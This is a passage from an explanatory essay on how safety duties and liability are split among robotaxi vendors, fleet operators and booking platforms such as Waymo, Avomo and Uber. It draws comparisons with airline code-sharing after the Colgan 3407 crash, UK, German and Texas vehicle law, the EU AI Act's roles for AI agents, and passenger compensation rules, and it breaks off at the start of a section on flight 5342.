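# Who is responsible for safety when the autonomy vendor, the operator and the platform are separate companies

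## The companies involved and the four kinds of responsibility

A robotaxi is a taxi with nobody at the wheel. The hardware and software that drive it are its automated driving system (ADS). In many cities, one company builds this system, another looks after the cars, and passengers book through a third. AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on someone's behalf, often reach the public in a similar way: one company trains the model behind the agent, another hosts it, and a business that had no part in building the agent deploys it. It is often unclear who has to keep such a service safe, partly because several firms each do a piece of the job and partly because people use the word "responsible" for at least four different duties.

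### One ride in Austin

When a passenger in Austin, Texas, requests an UberX, the Uber app may offer an available car nearby from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which the passenger taps to accept. Waymo describes the rest of the process on its page for riders. The car waits at the kerb for seven minutes with the passenger's initials on its roof, and the passenger unlocks it from the Uber app. During the ride, the passenger can get help from Uber's support staff through the app or from Waymo's Rider Support team through a screen in the car. Uber handles lost property, although the cabin cameras that might show where an item fell belong to Waymo.

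The car is an electric Jaguar I-PACE, and Waymo wrote the software that drives it. Avomo, an arm of the Spanish fleet group Moove Cars, charges, cleans and maintains it, according to the trade newsletter AV Fleet Tech's *Waymo hits 500k rides/week*. WeRide (2026), another of Avomo's partners, put Avomo's work in Austin and Atlanta at around 400 cars and more than 200 staff.

A single trip therefore involves four companies. Waymo is the autonomy vendor, which builds the system that makes the driving decisions. Avomo is the operator, which runs that system day to day. Uber is the platform, which users go through to reach the service. Jaguar is the vehicle maker, which builds the car that the driving software is installed in.

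In Austin, the companies' roles overlap. The deal announced by Waymo (2024) made Uber responsible for managing and dispatching the fleet, along with cleaning, repair and general depot work. Waymo kept the testing and operation of the "Waymo Driver" (its name for its ADS), roadside assistance and some of the rider support. Uber then brought in Avomo to handle the depots. Uber is therefore the platform and, through a contractor, much of the operator, while Waymo, the vendor, does some work that a fleet company might do elsewhere. An Avomo mechanic who finds a loose sensor works for Uber's contractor, while the engineers who know what that sensor does work for Waymo.

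"Operator" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, from the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, describes Waymo as the legal operator in every market it serves, including Austin and Atlanta. In this sense, the operator is the company legally responsible for the driving, even if another company cleans the cars.

### Whether the arrangement still stands

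As of 6 November 2026, people in Austin and Atlanta could still book a Waymo only through Uber, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*. Waymo has given notice that it will open its own app in both cities in January 2028. Uber told Transport Topics, in *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*, that the present fleet will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract expires. A smaller partnership in Phoenix, which began in 2023, has already ended, and Waymo took those cars back into its own fleet there, according to Reuters' *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix* (2026).

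Waymo's stated reason for cutting ties with Uber is commercial. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Bloomberg that Waymo wants a direct relationship with its riders, who cannot be sure of getting a Waymo through Uber (quoted in Slashdot, *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly*, 2026).

The Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Waymo and Uber also quarrelled over how the service was run. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026) summarises the report in Chinese. Waymo complained about how Uber routed the cars and how clean they were, while Uber felt hampered in deploying them. Uber's routing allegedly caused a group of Waymo cars to get lost in Atlanta in May 2026. Uber wrote a letter about Waymo cars illegally passing school buses.

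These accounts are anonymous and third-hand, so no single one is strong evidence. But they fit the division of work, since each company complains about the part the other handles. The Atlanta episode is the most interesting because, if the account is right, the company that dispatches the cars can get them into difficulty without touching the driving software. In that case, the division between "the vendor handles the driving" and "the platform handles the logistics" is less clear than it sounds.

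### Madrid, and companies that do it all

Nearly the same companies are involved in Madrid. TechNode's *WeRide and Uber to launch Spain's first robotaxi service* (2026) reported that Uber supplies the app and Avomo manages the fleet's day-to-day operations, but the autonomy vendor is WeRide, a Chinese company, instead of Waymo. The two vendors also differ in how much they leave to their partners. WeRide calls its approach "asset-light", which means that its partners put up money for the fleet. *Madrid se prepara para los robotaxis* (Luis A., 2026) pointed out that the register of Spain's traffic authority, the DGT, lists the test permit for the partnership's 20 cars under Avomo Cars. The same register lists a permit for 16 Waymo cars under Waymo itself, so either the fleet operator or the autonomy vendor can hold the permit under the same rules.

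The companies have not agreed on the terms either. In the press release announcing the Madrid service, WeRide's chief executive called WeRide a "trusted Robotaxi operator", and the head of Avomo's parent company called Avomo a "global autonomous mobility operator".

So far, Madrid shows more about how companies set up such a deal than about how it works under strain. Tests with a driver aboard began in September 2026 in an area of about 25 square kilometres between Alcobendas and Hortaleza (Lamor, 2026, *Los robotaxis en Madrid, un pulso entre tecnología acelerada y regulación lenta*). In late October the cars were still being tested, and the partners aimed to carry paying passengers by the end of the year if they met the technical and regulatory conditions.

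Separate fleet companies are becoming normal. Axios' *Hertz's next act* (2026) lists several that work for Waymo: Avis runs its depot in Dallas, Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive is building one in Nashville, and Moove (a Nigerian firm unrelated to Moove Cars) handles Phoenix and Miami. Hertz has signed up to manage a San Francisco fleet for Uber. Lucid builds the cars and Nuro the driving system, so a different company fills each of the four roles.

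At the other end is the company that keeps everything in house. Tesla comes closest, because it builds the car, writes the driving software and runs its own robotaxi service in Austin. An injured pedestrian there would know which company to contact, but not how a claim would be insured, because Tesla has not disclosed how it insures the service, according to Changing Lanes. Even where Waymo has its own app, it still buys its cars from a vehicle maker and hires other companies to run many of its depots.

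Uber has held several of these roles, in what S&P Global Mobility describes as three phases. From 2015 it developed its own driving system, until heavy losses and a fatal accident led it to sell the unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020. It then operated only as a platform, which moved the costs and risks of development onto its partners. By early 2026 it was investing in vehicles and charging hubs again. A company's role can therefore change within a few years, and a rule that assigns a duty to "the platform" may soon apply to a company that also owns the cars.

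### Airlines and AI agents

Airlines have had a similar split between companies for decades. In code-sharing, one airline (the marketing carrier) sells seats under its own flight code on a flight that another airline (the operating carrier) flies. Meenan (2010), in *What Is Code Sharing and How Does It Facilitate Air Travel?*, a talk at a symposium of the US accident investigator, gave the example of Pasco, a town of 55,000 in Washington State. Pasco had only 24 passengers a day whose final destination was Denver, too few to support even one flight by a major airline's own, larger aircraft. Regional airlines with smaller aircraft could fly the route three times a day because another 106 passengers were changing planes at United's Denver hub.

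Private contracts govern these relationships, and Meenan thought no two were identical. Federal regulation is more uniform. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each airline separately and licenses its crews and mechanics, and a federal rule requires that passengers receive direct notice of a code-share.

Uber resembles the marketing carrier in an airline code-share, and whoever runs the robotaxi resembles the operating carrier. But a code-share has two main parties, and the operating carrier provides both the pilots and the aircraft maintenance under a single certificate. In Austin, Waymo's software drives the cars and Avomo maintains them, so a robotaxi may have two operators. A marketing carrier is also an airline, with its own FAA certificate and experience of keeping aircraft safe, so it is in a fair position to judge its partner. Running a booking app does not give a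 platform the same competence in driving software.

For AI agents, the counterpart of the autonomy vendor is the model developer, which trains the model and usually keeps it on servers. It sells access through an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model over the internet and receive its output. The platform is a cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that sells access to other developers' models from its own data centres. The operator is the business that connects the model to its own records and tools and sets it to work on tasks such as refund requests.

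*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that is often longer than this. Several firms, in sequence or side by side, may each adapt the model for a narrower purpose before it reaches the business that uses it. The paper calls these firms "deployers" and the business the "user", whereas the EU's AI Act calls the business the "deployer". The paper puts the "recipient" at the end of the chain, as the person who is affected by what the agent does but had no part in producing it. A pedestrian in front of a robotaxi is in the same position.

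The comparison with robotaxis doesn't hold for the platform. Uber dispatches the cars, so it is involved in every trip. A cloud host passes requests and answers back and forth, but its customer, the business, decides what the agent is for. The operator's role also differs, and I think that difference matters more.

In Reed and colleagues' account, a business that uses an AI agent sets its goal, and the agent works out the means. The business therefore has far more influence over what can go wrong than a robotaxi depot operator like Avomo, which never tells a car where to go. But the business may know less than it needs to. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not what customers will do with them, and what developers know does not always reach the businesses using the models.

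### Four duties under one word

In its 2024 announcement, Waymo said it would remain "responsible" for testing and operating its driving system, meaning that it does the work. Changing Lanes writes that Waymo "retains responsibility" for the system in Austin and Atlanta, meaning that Waymo answers for the damage if the system hurts someone. Both statements can be true, but neither establishes who must report a crash to the authorities or who may take the cars off the road.

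Responsibility for safety can be divided into four duties. The duty to prevent harm applies before anything has happened, and includes testing the software, changing the tyres and cleaning the sensors. The duty to pay arises once somebody has suffered a loss. The duty to report means telling a public authority what went wrong, within a set time and in enough detail to be useful. The duty to stop means halting a car, or a whole fleet, when continuing would be dangerous.

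The school bus cases in Austin test this distinction well. During the 2025–26 school year, the city's school district documented at least 25 cases of Waymo cars passing buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Changing Lanes recounts that Waymo corrected the software through a recall in December 2025, but more cases followed in January and another in March. A company's promise to pay for injuries does not directly address this problem, because there is nobody to compensate unless a child is hurt. Prevention was up to Waymo because only Waymo could change the software. The school district counted the cases, although it had no part in the business.

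Suppose a wheel bearing fails during a ride and the car hits a cyclist. For each duty, the table lists one company that could hold at least part of it.

| Duty | A wheel bearing fails | The car passes a stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Avomo, which maintains the car | Waymo, which wrote the driving software |
| Pay | Waymo, if the liability it accepts extends to mechanical faults | Nobody, unless someone is hurt; then Waymo |
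| Report | Jaguar, if the bearing had a manufacturing defect | Waymo, once it treats the fault as a safety defect |
| Stop | Uber, which can stop sending passengers to the fleet | Waymo, which can withdraw or change the software |

In the wheel case each duty falls to a different company, while in the school bus case nearly all of them fall to Waymo, although the passenger, the car and the contracts are the same. Real cases will not divide as neatly. A federal order requires companies that run automated vehicles to disclose crashes, so Waymo would have to report the crash involving the cyclist regardless of what Jaguar did. Uber can stop future bookings, but a car already on the road with a bad wheel keeps going until Waymo's system or someone at Waymo stops it.

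## Which company counts as the operator

When one US airline sells a flight and another flies it, federal law treats the one with operational control as the operator. John Duncan, who managed the FAA division that oversees airlines, defined operational control in *Regulatory Oversight of Code-Sharing Arrangements Between US Carriers* (2010) as authority over "initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". The airline that flies the aircraft under its own FAA certificate has operational control and the legal duties that go with it. The FAA regards code-sharing as a marketing agreement, so those duties are the same whether that airline or a partner sells the seats.

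Owning an airline or putting a brand on its aircraft does not give a company operational control. Some regional airlines are wholly owned by the large airline whose passengers they carry, but each still needs its own certificate. Delta Connection is a brand name painted on aircraft, not an airline. Because such names could hide which company is in charge, the FAA makes each airline register every business name it uses and the tail number of every aircraft it flies. The airline must also display the certificate holder's name on the outside of the aircraft, in letters that an inspector can read from the ground.

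Commercial influence is harder to separate from control, because the airline that sells the tickets often decides when and where the aircraft flies. Congress considered this problem after a crash in 2009.

### Colgan Air flight 3407

On 12 February 2009, a Bombardier turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. Continental Airlines had sold the flight as Continental Connection, but Colgan Air, a regional airline, operated it.

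The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, attributed the crash to the captain. Its report, *Loss of Control on Approach*, says he responded wrongly to the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, and the aircraft stalled and never recovered. The NTSB listed four contributing factors: the crew did not monitor their airspeed, they broke the rule against unnecessary conversation during an approach, the captain managed the flight poorly, and Colgan had inadequate procedures for choosing and managing speed in icing conditions. The NTSB did not list Continental as a factor, and it addressed all 25 of its new recommendations to the FAA.

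Passengers had little reason to think about Colgan. Elly Kausner, a 24-year-old law student who died in the crash, had bought her ticket online from Continental without knowing that Colgan, an airline she had never heard of, would fly the last leg, according to CBS News' *NTSB Probes Safety Of Airline Partnerships*. Her confirmation email thanked her for flying Continental. Her father, John Kausner, said the name would not have helped her much, since she could not have judged whether a small, unfamiliar airline was safe.

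Sellers had to disclose the operating carrier, but many did it badly. Auditors for the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General telephoned 16 travel agents, and 14 failed to identify the operating carrier correctly, even when asked (*Growth of Domestic Airline Code Sharing Warrants Increased Attention*, 2013). The department replied that only 3 of the 55,181 consumer complaints it had received in five years were about code-share disclosure. The low number is weak evidence that disclosure was working, because passengers who never learned that another airline flew them would not have known to complain.

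In June 2010, Continental's chief executive, Jeffrey Smisek, testified before a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives about a planned merger with United. Representative John Boccieri said that Colgan had taught its pilots to recognise an approaching stall but not to recover from a full one, and that Colgan had explained that the FAA did not require recovery training. Smisek agreed that the training had been unsatisfactory. He said that Continental had not known about the deficiency and that the FAA was responsible for finding it. Continental had not trained the pilots or maintained or operated the aircraft.

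This was correct as an account of operational control. But Boccieri told Smisek that Continental was still responsible, and the subcommittee's chairman, Jerry Costello, said that airlines hiring regional partners could not rely on the FAA alone. Smisek also argued that Continental lacked the resources to answer for the safety of every carrier in the world. That is a fair point about foreign partners with their own regulators, but a much weaker one about a domestic airline flying under Continental's name. When another member accused him of disclaiming any responsibility for his partners' pilots, Smisek denied having said so and said that Continental required its regional carriers to be safe.

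Requiring a partner to be safe takes less work than checking that it is. United's chief executive, Glenn Tilton, told the same hearing that United audited its regional partners and had sometimes found that they fell short. So a marketing carrier could examine its partner's training without operating the flights itself. The Office of Inspector General noted that Colgan's training in crew resource management, which covers how pilots share work and check each other, was less robust than Continental's, and that Colgan adopted parts of Continental's programme after the crash. Nobody can know whether adopting them earlier would have prevented the crash.

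In *Continental CEO Tries to Shift Blame to FAA* (2010), the Families of Continental Flight 3407 accused Smisek of hiding behind the code-share agreement. He and the families were partly arguing about different duties. Smisek was describing who operated the aircraft, while the families were asking who could have prevented the crash, which may include a company that didn't operate the aircraft.

The NTSB discussed the subject at a two-day symposium in October 2010, where Duncan presented his definition. The symposium followed five accidents involving regional airlines. Rosenkrans (2010), in *Code-Sharing Collectivism*, reported that the participants did not settle when investigators should name a commercial agreement as a latent cause, meaning a condition that exists long before an accident and makes it more likely.

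John Prater, the head of the pilots' union, thought code-sharing itself was harmless. He objected to contracts that pay a regional airline a fee per departure, because they leave it very little room to change its revenue, and to the exhausting schedules that many carriers were flying. Roger Cohen, who represented the regional airlines, called it unfair to suggest without evidence that any of them would save money at the expense of safety. Safety executives from Delta and US Airways conceded that they had set no firm standard for how their partners hired pilots. Delta's Ken Hylander said that nine airlines in a room would always disagree about what works best, and that this was partly why each had its own certificate.

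NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman said in her *Closing Statement* (2010) at the board's event on code-sharing that "name-sharing" might be a clearer term, because one airline lends the other its name and reputation. She acknowledged that some people thought the board was exceeding its remit by holding the event.

### Whether setting the schedule amounts to control

The large airline sells the tickets, schedules the aircraft and often supplies ground services and fuel. The best evidence on Prater's complaint comes from the Office of Inspector General, whose auditors obtained 13 agreements between large and regional airlines. Twelve contained financial incentives for punctuality. Some made payment depend on a minimum performance, such as completing 95% of scheduled flights for three months out of any six. A captain has every right to cancel a flight because of ice, but the cancellation may cost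 the regional airline money.

The FAA reviewed none of these agreements for safety because it considered them purely financial. After the Colgan crash it had promised to seek the authority to review them, but it dropped the idea. When the auditors recommended that it at least examine the performance incentives, the FAA only partly agreed, and the department objected that the auditors had not identified a single agreement that needed more scrutiny. The objection is partly fair, because the auditors showed that the contracts put pressure on regional airlines but not that any flight had left when it should have stayed on the ground.

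A simple test of who has control is whose decision stands when the two companies disagree about a particular flight. If the marketing carrier wants the flight to leave and the operating carrier refuses, the aircraft stays where it is, so the operating carrier has operational control. But the marketing carrier helps to decide what the operating carrier loses by refusing, how tight the schedule is, and whether the operating carrier still has the work next year. This power over risk is a good reason for the marketing carrier to share the duty to prevent harm, but not to call it a second operator, because two companies with authority over the same flight could give conflicting orders or each leave a decision to the other.

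This reasoning works less well in Austin, where operational control is split between companies. Uber dispatches the cars, so it does much of the initiating, while Waymo's software conducts the trip. A marketing carrier such as Continental publishes its schedule well before departure, and the operating carrier then decides whether each flight can go. Uber's system sends a particular car to a particular street within minutes, which brings Uber closer to operational control than Continental was.

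Suppose Uber's system sends a car towards a flooded underpass. If Waymo's software detects the flood and rejects the trip, Waymo makes the final decision, just as the captain does. If the software does not detect the danger, Uber's choice of destination stands. The Atlanta episode, in which Uber's routing allegedly got a group of Waymo cars lost, would be a mild example of the second situation.

### Britain's two roles

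Britain has avoided the problem of naming one operator by creating two roles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle keeps meeting that test. A vehicle that makes journeys with no responsible person inside also needs a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during those journeys.

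The self-driving entity and the licensed operator must both be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes their work in more detail. The self-driving entity needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator and pay any penalties. The licensed operator would deal with maintenance, passengers in difficulty, badly secured loads, emergencies and situations that the driving system cannot handle. It would have to monitor its vehicles and might need to send out a support crew. If it ran a fleet, it would probably also arrange the insurance.

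Waymo would naturally be the self-driving entity for its own cars. The licensed operator could be a fleet company like Avomo, or it could also be Waymo, since one company may hold both roles. If a car passed a stopped school bus, the self-driving entity would be responsible. If a passenger collapsed, the licensed operator would have to notice and get help.

Some cases would involve both companies. If a car stops on a level crossing because it cannot interpret the lights, the self-driving entity is responsible for the car's failure to drive properly, and the licensed operator is responsible for how quickly someone notices and gets it moved. If the car stays there, both are at fault, and a regulator can pursue each without first deciding which one was the operator.

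The Act also makes it a crime for either company to give the government false information that bears on safety, or to withhold information that it must provide. Under section 24, the maximum sentence is two years in prison. It rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a type of incident and someone then dies or is seriously injured in an incident of that type. Senior managers who consent to the offence are also guilty.

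Little of this is in operation yet. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The transport minister Simon Lightwood said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the statement would go before Parliament in 2027. The draft in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that the cars should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. It leaves the details of authorisation to a later consultation. The operator's licence is at an earlier stage. Until March 2026 the Department for Transport was asking what an operator would need to detect problems. The law firm Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) expects the whole Act to be in force from late 2027.

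The part of the Act that covers permits for passenger services took effect first, on 15 May 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). The UK government's *Automated passenger services (APS) permitting scheme consultation* (2025) explained that the permits would cover early pilots and continue once the rest of the Act applied. In London, the national government can grant a permit only if the city's transport authority consents. Companies hoped to start carrying passengers there before the end of 2026, but none had done so as of October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). London's first robotaxi passengers may therefore travel under a permit before any company holds either of the two safety roles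 that the Act created.

### Germany and Texas

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended for autonomous driving in 2021, divides duties among three parties. The keeper is the person or company that has the use of the vehicle and bears its running costs, usually the fleet company. It must maintain the driving system and ensure that someone carries out the technical supervision. The technical supervisor must be a human, and can switch off the autonomous function and approve a manoeuvre when the car sends a request. The manufacturer must show the federal vehicle authority that the car's electronics and radio link are secure, assess the risks, and train the people who will run the car.

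Britain's licensed operator has many of the duties that Germany divides between the keeper and the supervisor. The closest German match for Britain's self-driving entity is the manufacturer, although that term fits poorly when one company builds the car and another builds the driving system. In Waymo's Jaguar robotaxis, for example, Jaguar manufactures the car, but Waymo is the company that understands its driving decisions.

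In Texas, a 2017 law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when authorities assess compliance with traffic law, even if the owner is nowhere near the car. This suits Waymo's service in Austin, where Waymo both wrote the software and runs it. When a Waymo car illegally passes a school bus, the police can identify the operator without examining Uber's contract with Avomo.

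The Texas rule is harder to apply once a vendor sells its system. If a fleet company buys cars with the driving software installed, it may own the hardware while the vendor keeps the rights to the code and continues to update it. Either company could then claim that the other owns "the system". Britain avoids this argument by naming the self-driving entity in a public register. The Texas rule also covers only compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws, so it does not decide who pays an injured person or who must monitor the trip.

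### An outsourced remote-assistance team

Robotaxis sometimes send requests for help to people in a control room. The Department for Transport distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person identifies an object or suggests a path, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes. The department believes assistance should never be safety-critical and the automated system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

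Suppose a fleet operator hires a contractor abroad to provide the assistance. A car stops at roadworks, and an assistant has to tell it which lane is open. The assistant picks the wrong lane, and the car drives into it and hits a worker. This formally counts as assistance because the assistant never touched the brakes, but the answer put the car in front of the worker, and choosing a lane at roadworks seems clearly safety-critical. The department's distinction works only if the car can check the advice and reject it.

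In Britain, a licensed operator that contracts out work would remain the operator, and the department says it would keep the ultimate legal responsibility for overseeing the journey. The department expects some operators to contract out maintenance, data management and even remote operations. The self-driving entity would also face questions, because its system accepted bad advice. The department has not yet decided what training the assistants need, what hours they may work, how many cars one person may support at once, or how to limit contracting out.

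Distance could make the accident harder to investigate. The Automated Vehicles Act lets the government require a regulated company to produce a named person for questioning if that person has done paid work for the company "in whatever capacity", even if they have no other connection with the UK. That wording may well cover a contractor's employee. However, the company only has to take reasonable steps, and it has less control over a contractor's staff than over its own.

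Under German law, an assistant who approves the car's manoeuvres is acting as its technical supervisor. The legal duties of that role apply to the assistant even if a contractor employs them, and the car's keeper must still ensure that the work is done. In Texas, the owner of the driving system would still count as the operator for traffic offences, regardless of the contract.

All three legal systems therefore stop a company from giving away its own role by hiring someone else to do the work. Continental, however, had never been the operator of the Buffalo flight, so it had none of an operator's legal duties.

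### Providers and deployers of AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two main roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal purposes. (The Act leaves the driving systems of cars largely to vehicle law.)

The heaviest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, and have it assessed before release. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs.

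"Under its authority" resembles operational control. A business that deploys an AI agent decides when it starts, what it is for and when to switch it off. But how the agent behaves while running depends on a model that the business did not train and usually cannot inspect. An airline with operational control employs the pilots and can retrain them, whereas a deployer can change its instructions to the agent, limit what the agent can access, or stop using it.

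Under Article 25, a company that did not build a high-risk system becomes its provider if it puts its own name or trademark on the system or modifies it substantially. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that buys a general chatbot and uses it to decide who gets a loan would take on the provider's duties.

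The AI Act's rule on names is the reverse of the aviation rule. Colgan kept its duties even though the flight carried Continental's name. Had the AI Act's rule applied to airlines, selling the flight as Continental Connection could have made Continental answer for the service as if it had created it. A company that wants customers to trust its name takes on the accompanying duties by default, though the companies may divide them differently by contract. That is close to what the Buffalo families wanted. The drawback is that the company with the best-known name may know little about how the system works.

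Article 25 only partly deals with that problem. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider by supplying information and reasonable technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the bank with all of a provider's duties and no right to the vendor's help under Article 25. However, developers of general-purpose models must separately give documentation to companies that build on their models, which should soften the effect.

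### A hosted model with new tools

Suppose a shop buys a finished customer-service agent that answers questions about deliveries. The shop then connects the agent to its payment system to issue refunds and to its customer records to correct addresses. A customer might now trick the agent into paying out money, or the agent might overwrite thousands of records by mistake. Yet the shop is still a deployer, because refunds and address changes are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

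Next, the shop has the same agent rank job applicants by their CVs. The shop has added no tools, and the agent cannot spend or delete anything. But recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so the shop has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The legal role depends on what the agent is for and hardly at all on what it can do. That makes sense for protecting applicants from unfair treatment, but it is a poor guide for accidents, because the most important decision was to let the agent move money, and that decision did not change the shop's legal role.

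Many businesses build their own agent from a model they reach through a cloud service instead of buying a finished one. A shop that does this is likely to be both provider and deployer from the start, because it develops the system and puts it into service for its own use. The model developer remains the provider of the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change takes a large amount of computing, as a rule more than a third of what the original training took. Connecting tools to a model involves no training, so it would not meet that threshold. The cloud company is generally neither the provider nor the deployer of the shop's agent, although it runs the model on its machines and could cut off the agent's access to it.

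## Whom an injured person can hold liable

A person injured by a robotaxi (the claimant) can sue every company that a liability rule applies to, and does not have to work out which one counts as the operator. Several rules may apply to the same crash. A passenger and a bystander have different options because the passenger, unlike the bystander, has a contract with at least one of the companies.

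### Four routes to compensation

The most general claim an injured person can bring is negligence. They have to show that a company owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused the injury. In the earlier example, a wheel bearing fails and sends a car into a cyclist. If an Avomo mechanic ignored a grinding noise, the cyclist can argue that Avomo was negligent. If Waymo's computers had logged the vibration for a week and nobody acted on it, the cyclist can argue that Waymo was negligent too. Negligence is hard to prove here because the companies being sued hold the maintenance log and the car's data.

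Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A defect is easy to prove in a bearing that left the factory with a crack, because an expert can compare it with a sound one. It is harder to prove in driving software. Every car in the fleet may run the same code, so the claimant has to challenge the design itself, which in many US states means proving that a safer design was feasible. American courts have also disagreed about whether software alone is a product, although this matters less once the software is built into a car.

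Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's fault. Avomo is liable for its mechanic's mistakes at work even if its managers did everything right. But a company is not normally vicariously liable for an independent contractor, a separate business that decides how to do the job. Uber hired Avomo as a contractor, so the cyclist would normally need to show that Uber was itself careless, perhaps by ignoring complaints about the depot.

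The fourth route is open only to passengers. A company that transports the public for money, known as a common carrier, owes its passengers more than ordinary care. California's Civil Code requires "the utmost care and diligence" from anyone who carries people for reward. Courts often hold a carrier to this duty even when it hires another company to do the driving, which helps injured passengers when several companies share the work.

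| Route | What the claimant has to show | Likely defendants in Austin | Can a bystander use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company's own carelessness caused the injury | Avomo for maintenance, Waymo for the software, Uber for dispatch | Yes |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the injury | Waymo or Jaguar | Yes |
| Vicarious liability | Someone the company answers for was at fault | The employer of the person at fault | Yes |
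| Carrier's duty | The carrier fell short of the high standard it owes passengers | Waymo, and Uber if a court treats it as a carrier | No |

### What the passenger's contract changes

The contract under which a carrier owes a passenger a duty may also take away the passenger's right to go to court. Uber's terms of service send riders' disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026). An arbitrator's decision does not bind anyone in later cases. The cyclist has accepted no terms and can sue in open court, where an appeal ruling could settle the law for everybody. If passengers bring most of the early claims, courts may therefore take a long time to decide who is liable when a robotaxi injures someone. It is less clear whether a friend who rides along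 on someone else's booking must arbitrate, since the friend may never have agreed to the terms.

When several companies share the blame, a bystander may not be able to collect the full loss. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect all of it from any liable company, which must then recover the others' shares. Texas applies this rule only to a defendant that bears more than half of the responsibility. Suppose the cyclist in Austin loses $2 million and a jury assigns 45% of the responsibility to Waymo, 35% to Avomo and 20% to Uber. Waymo owes $900,000, Avomo $700,000 and Uber $400,000. If Avomo can pay only $500,000, the cyclist cannot collect the remaining $200,000 from the other two. If the jury had assigned Waymo 55%, the cyclist could have collected the full $2 million from Waymo. The more companies share the work, the less likely it is that any one of them bears more than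 half of the responsibility.

### The Montreal Convention

International air travel has a much simpler rule for passengers. The Montreal Convention of 1999, a treaty, sets out what airlines owe for death, injury, delay and lost baggage. Ireland's parliament gave it legal force through the *Air Navigation and Transport (International Conventions) Act 2004*, which includes the treaty's text as a schedule.

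Under Article 39, the contracting carrier is the airline that makes the contract with the passenger "as a principal", meaning on its own account rather than as an agent. The actual carrier is the airline that performs all or part of the journey with the contracting carrier's authority, which a court presumes unless someone proves otherwise. In a code-share, the contracting carrier is normally the marketing carrier and the actual carrier is the operating carrier.

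Article 40 makes the contracting carrier liable for the whole journey and the actual carrier liable only for the part it flies. If one airline sells a ticket from Dublin to Denver via Chicago and a partner flies the second leg, the seller is liable for both legs and the partner only for the second.

Under Article 41, anything either airline does wrong in relation to the partner's leg also counts as the other's wrong. For example, a mistake by the partner's pilot is legally the seller's mistake too. However, the seller's conduct cannot raise the partner's liability above the Convention's limits, and any extra promises the seller made do not bind the partner without its consent.

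Article 45 lets the claimant sue either airline, or both, together or separately. If the claimant sues only one, that airline can require the other to join the case. Article 48 leaves the airlines free to divide the cost between themselves afterwards, including through an indemnity. Article 47 voids any contract term that would relieve either airline of liability to the passenger. The passenger cannot collect twice, because Article 44 caps the combined total at the most that a court could award against either airline.

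The passenger does not have to prove negligence at first either. If an accident kills or injures a passenger, the Convention makes the carrier pay proven losses up to about 152,000 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), or roughly $200,000. Above that amount, the carrier can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault.

These rules would have helped the family of Elly Kausner, who thought she was flying with Continental, but she died on a flight from Newark to Buffalo, and the Convention covers only international journeys. The agreed starting point and destination must be in two countries that have joined the treaty, or in one such country with an agreed stop abroad. The whole journey on the ticket counts, so a passenger connecting from London may have Convention rights on a domestic flight, while someone on the same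 flight who started in Newark has to rely on ordinary American negligence law.

The Convention's rules are also suitable for domestic flights. The Irish Act lets the transport minister extend them to domestic flights by order. The EU has applied them to its own airlines' domestic services, but the United States has not done the same.

The Convention also does not cover people on the ground, such as the man who died in his house near Buffalo. He had no contract with Continental or Colgan, so his family could not have used Article 45 to choose which airline to sue, even if the flight had been international.

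### The claims over flight 5342

A later accident shows how much harder it is to hold the selling airline liable on a domestic route. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet from Wichita, Kansas, collided with a US Army helicopter while approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. PSA Airlines operated the jet as American Airlines flight 5342 (NTSB, 2026).

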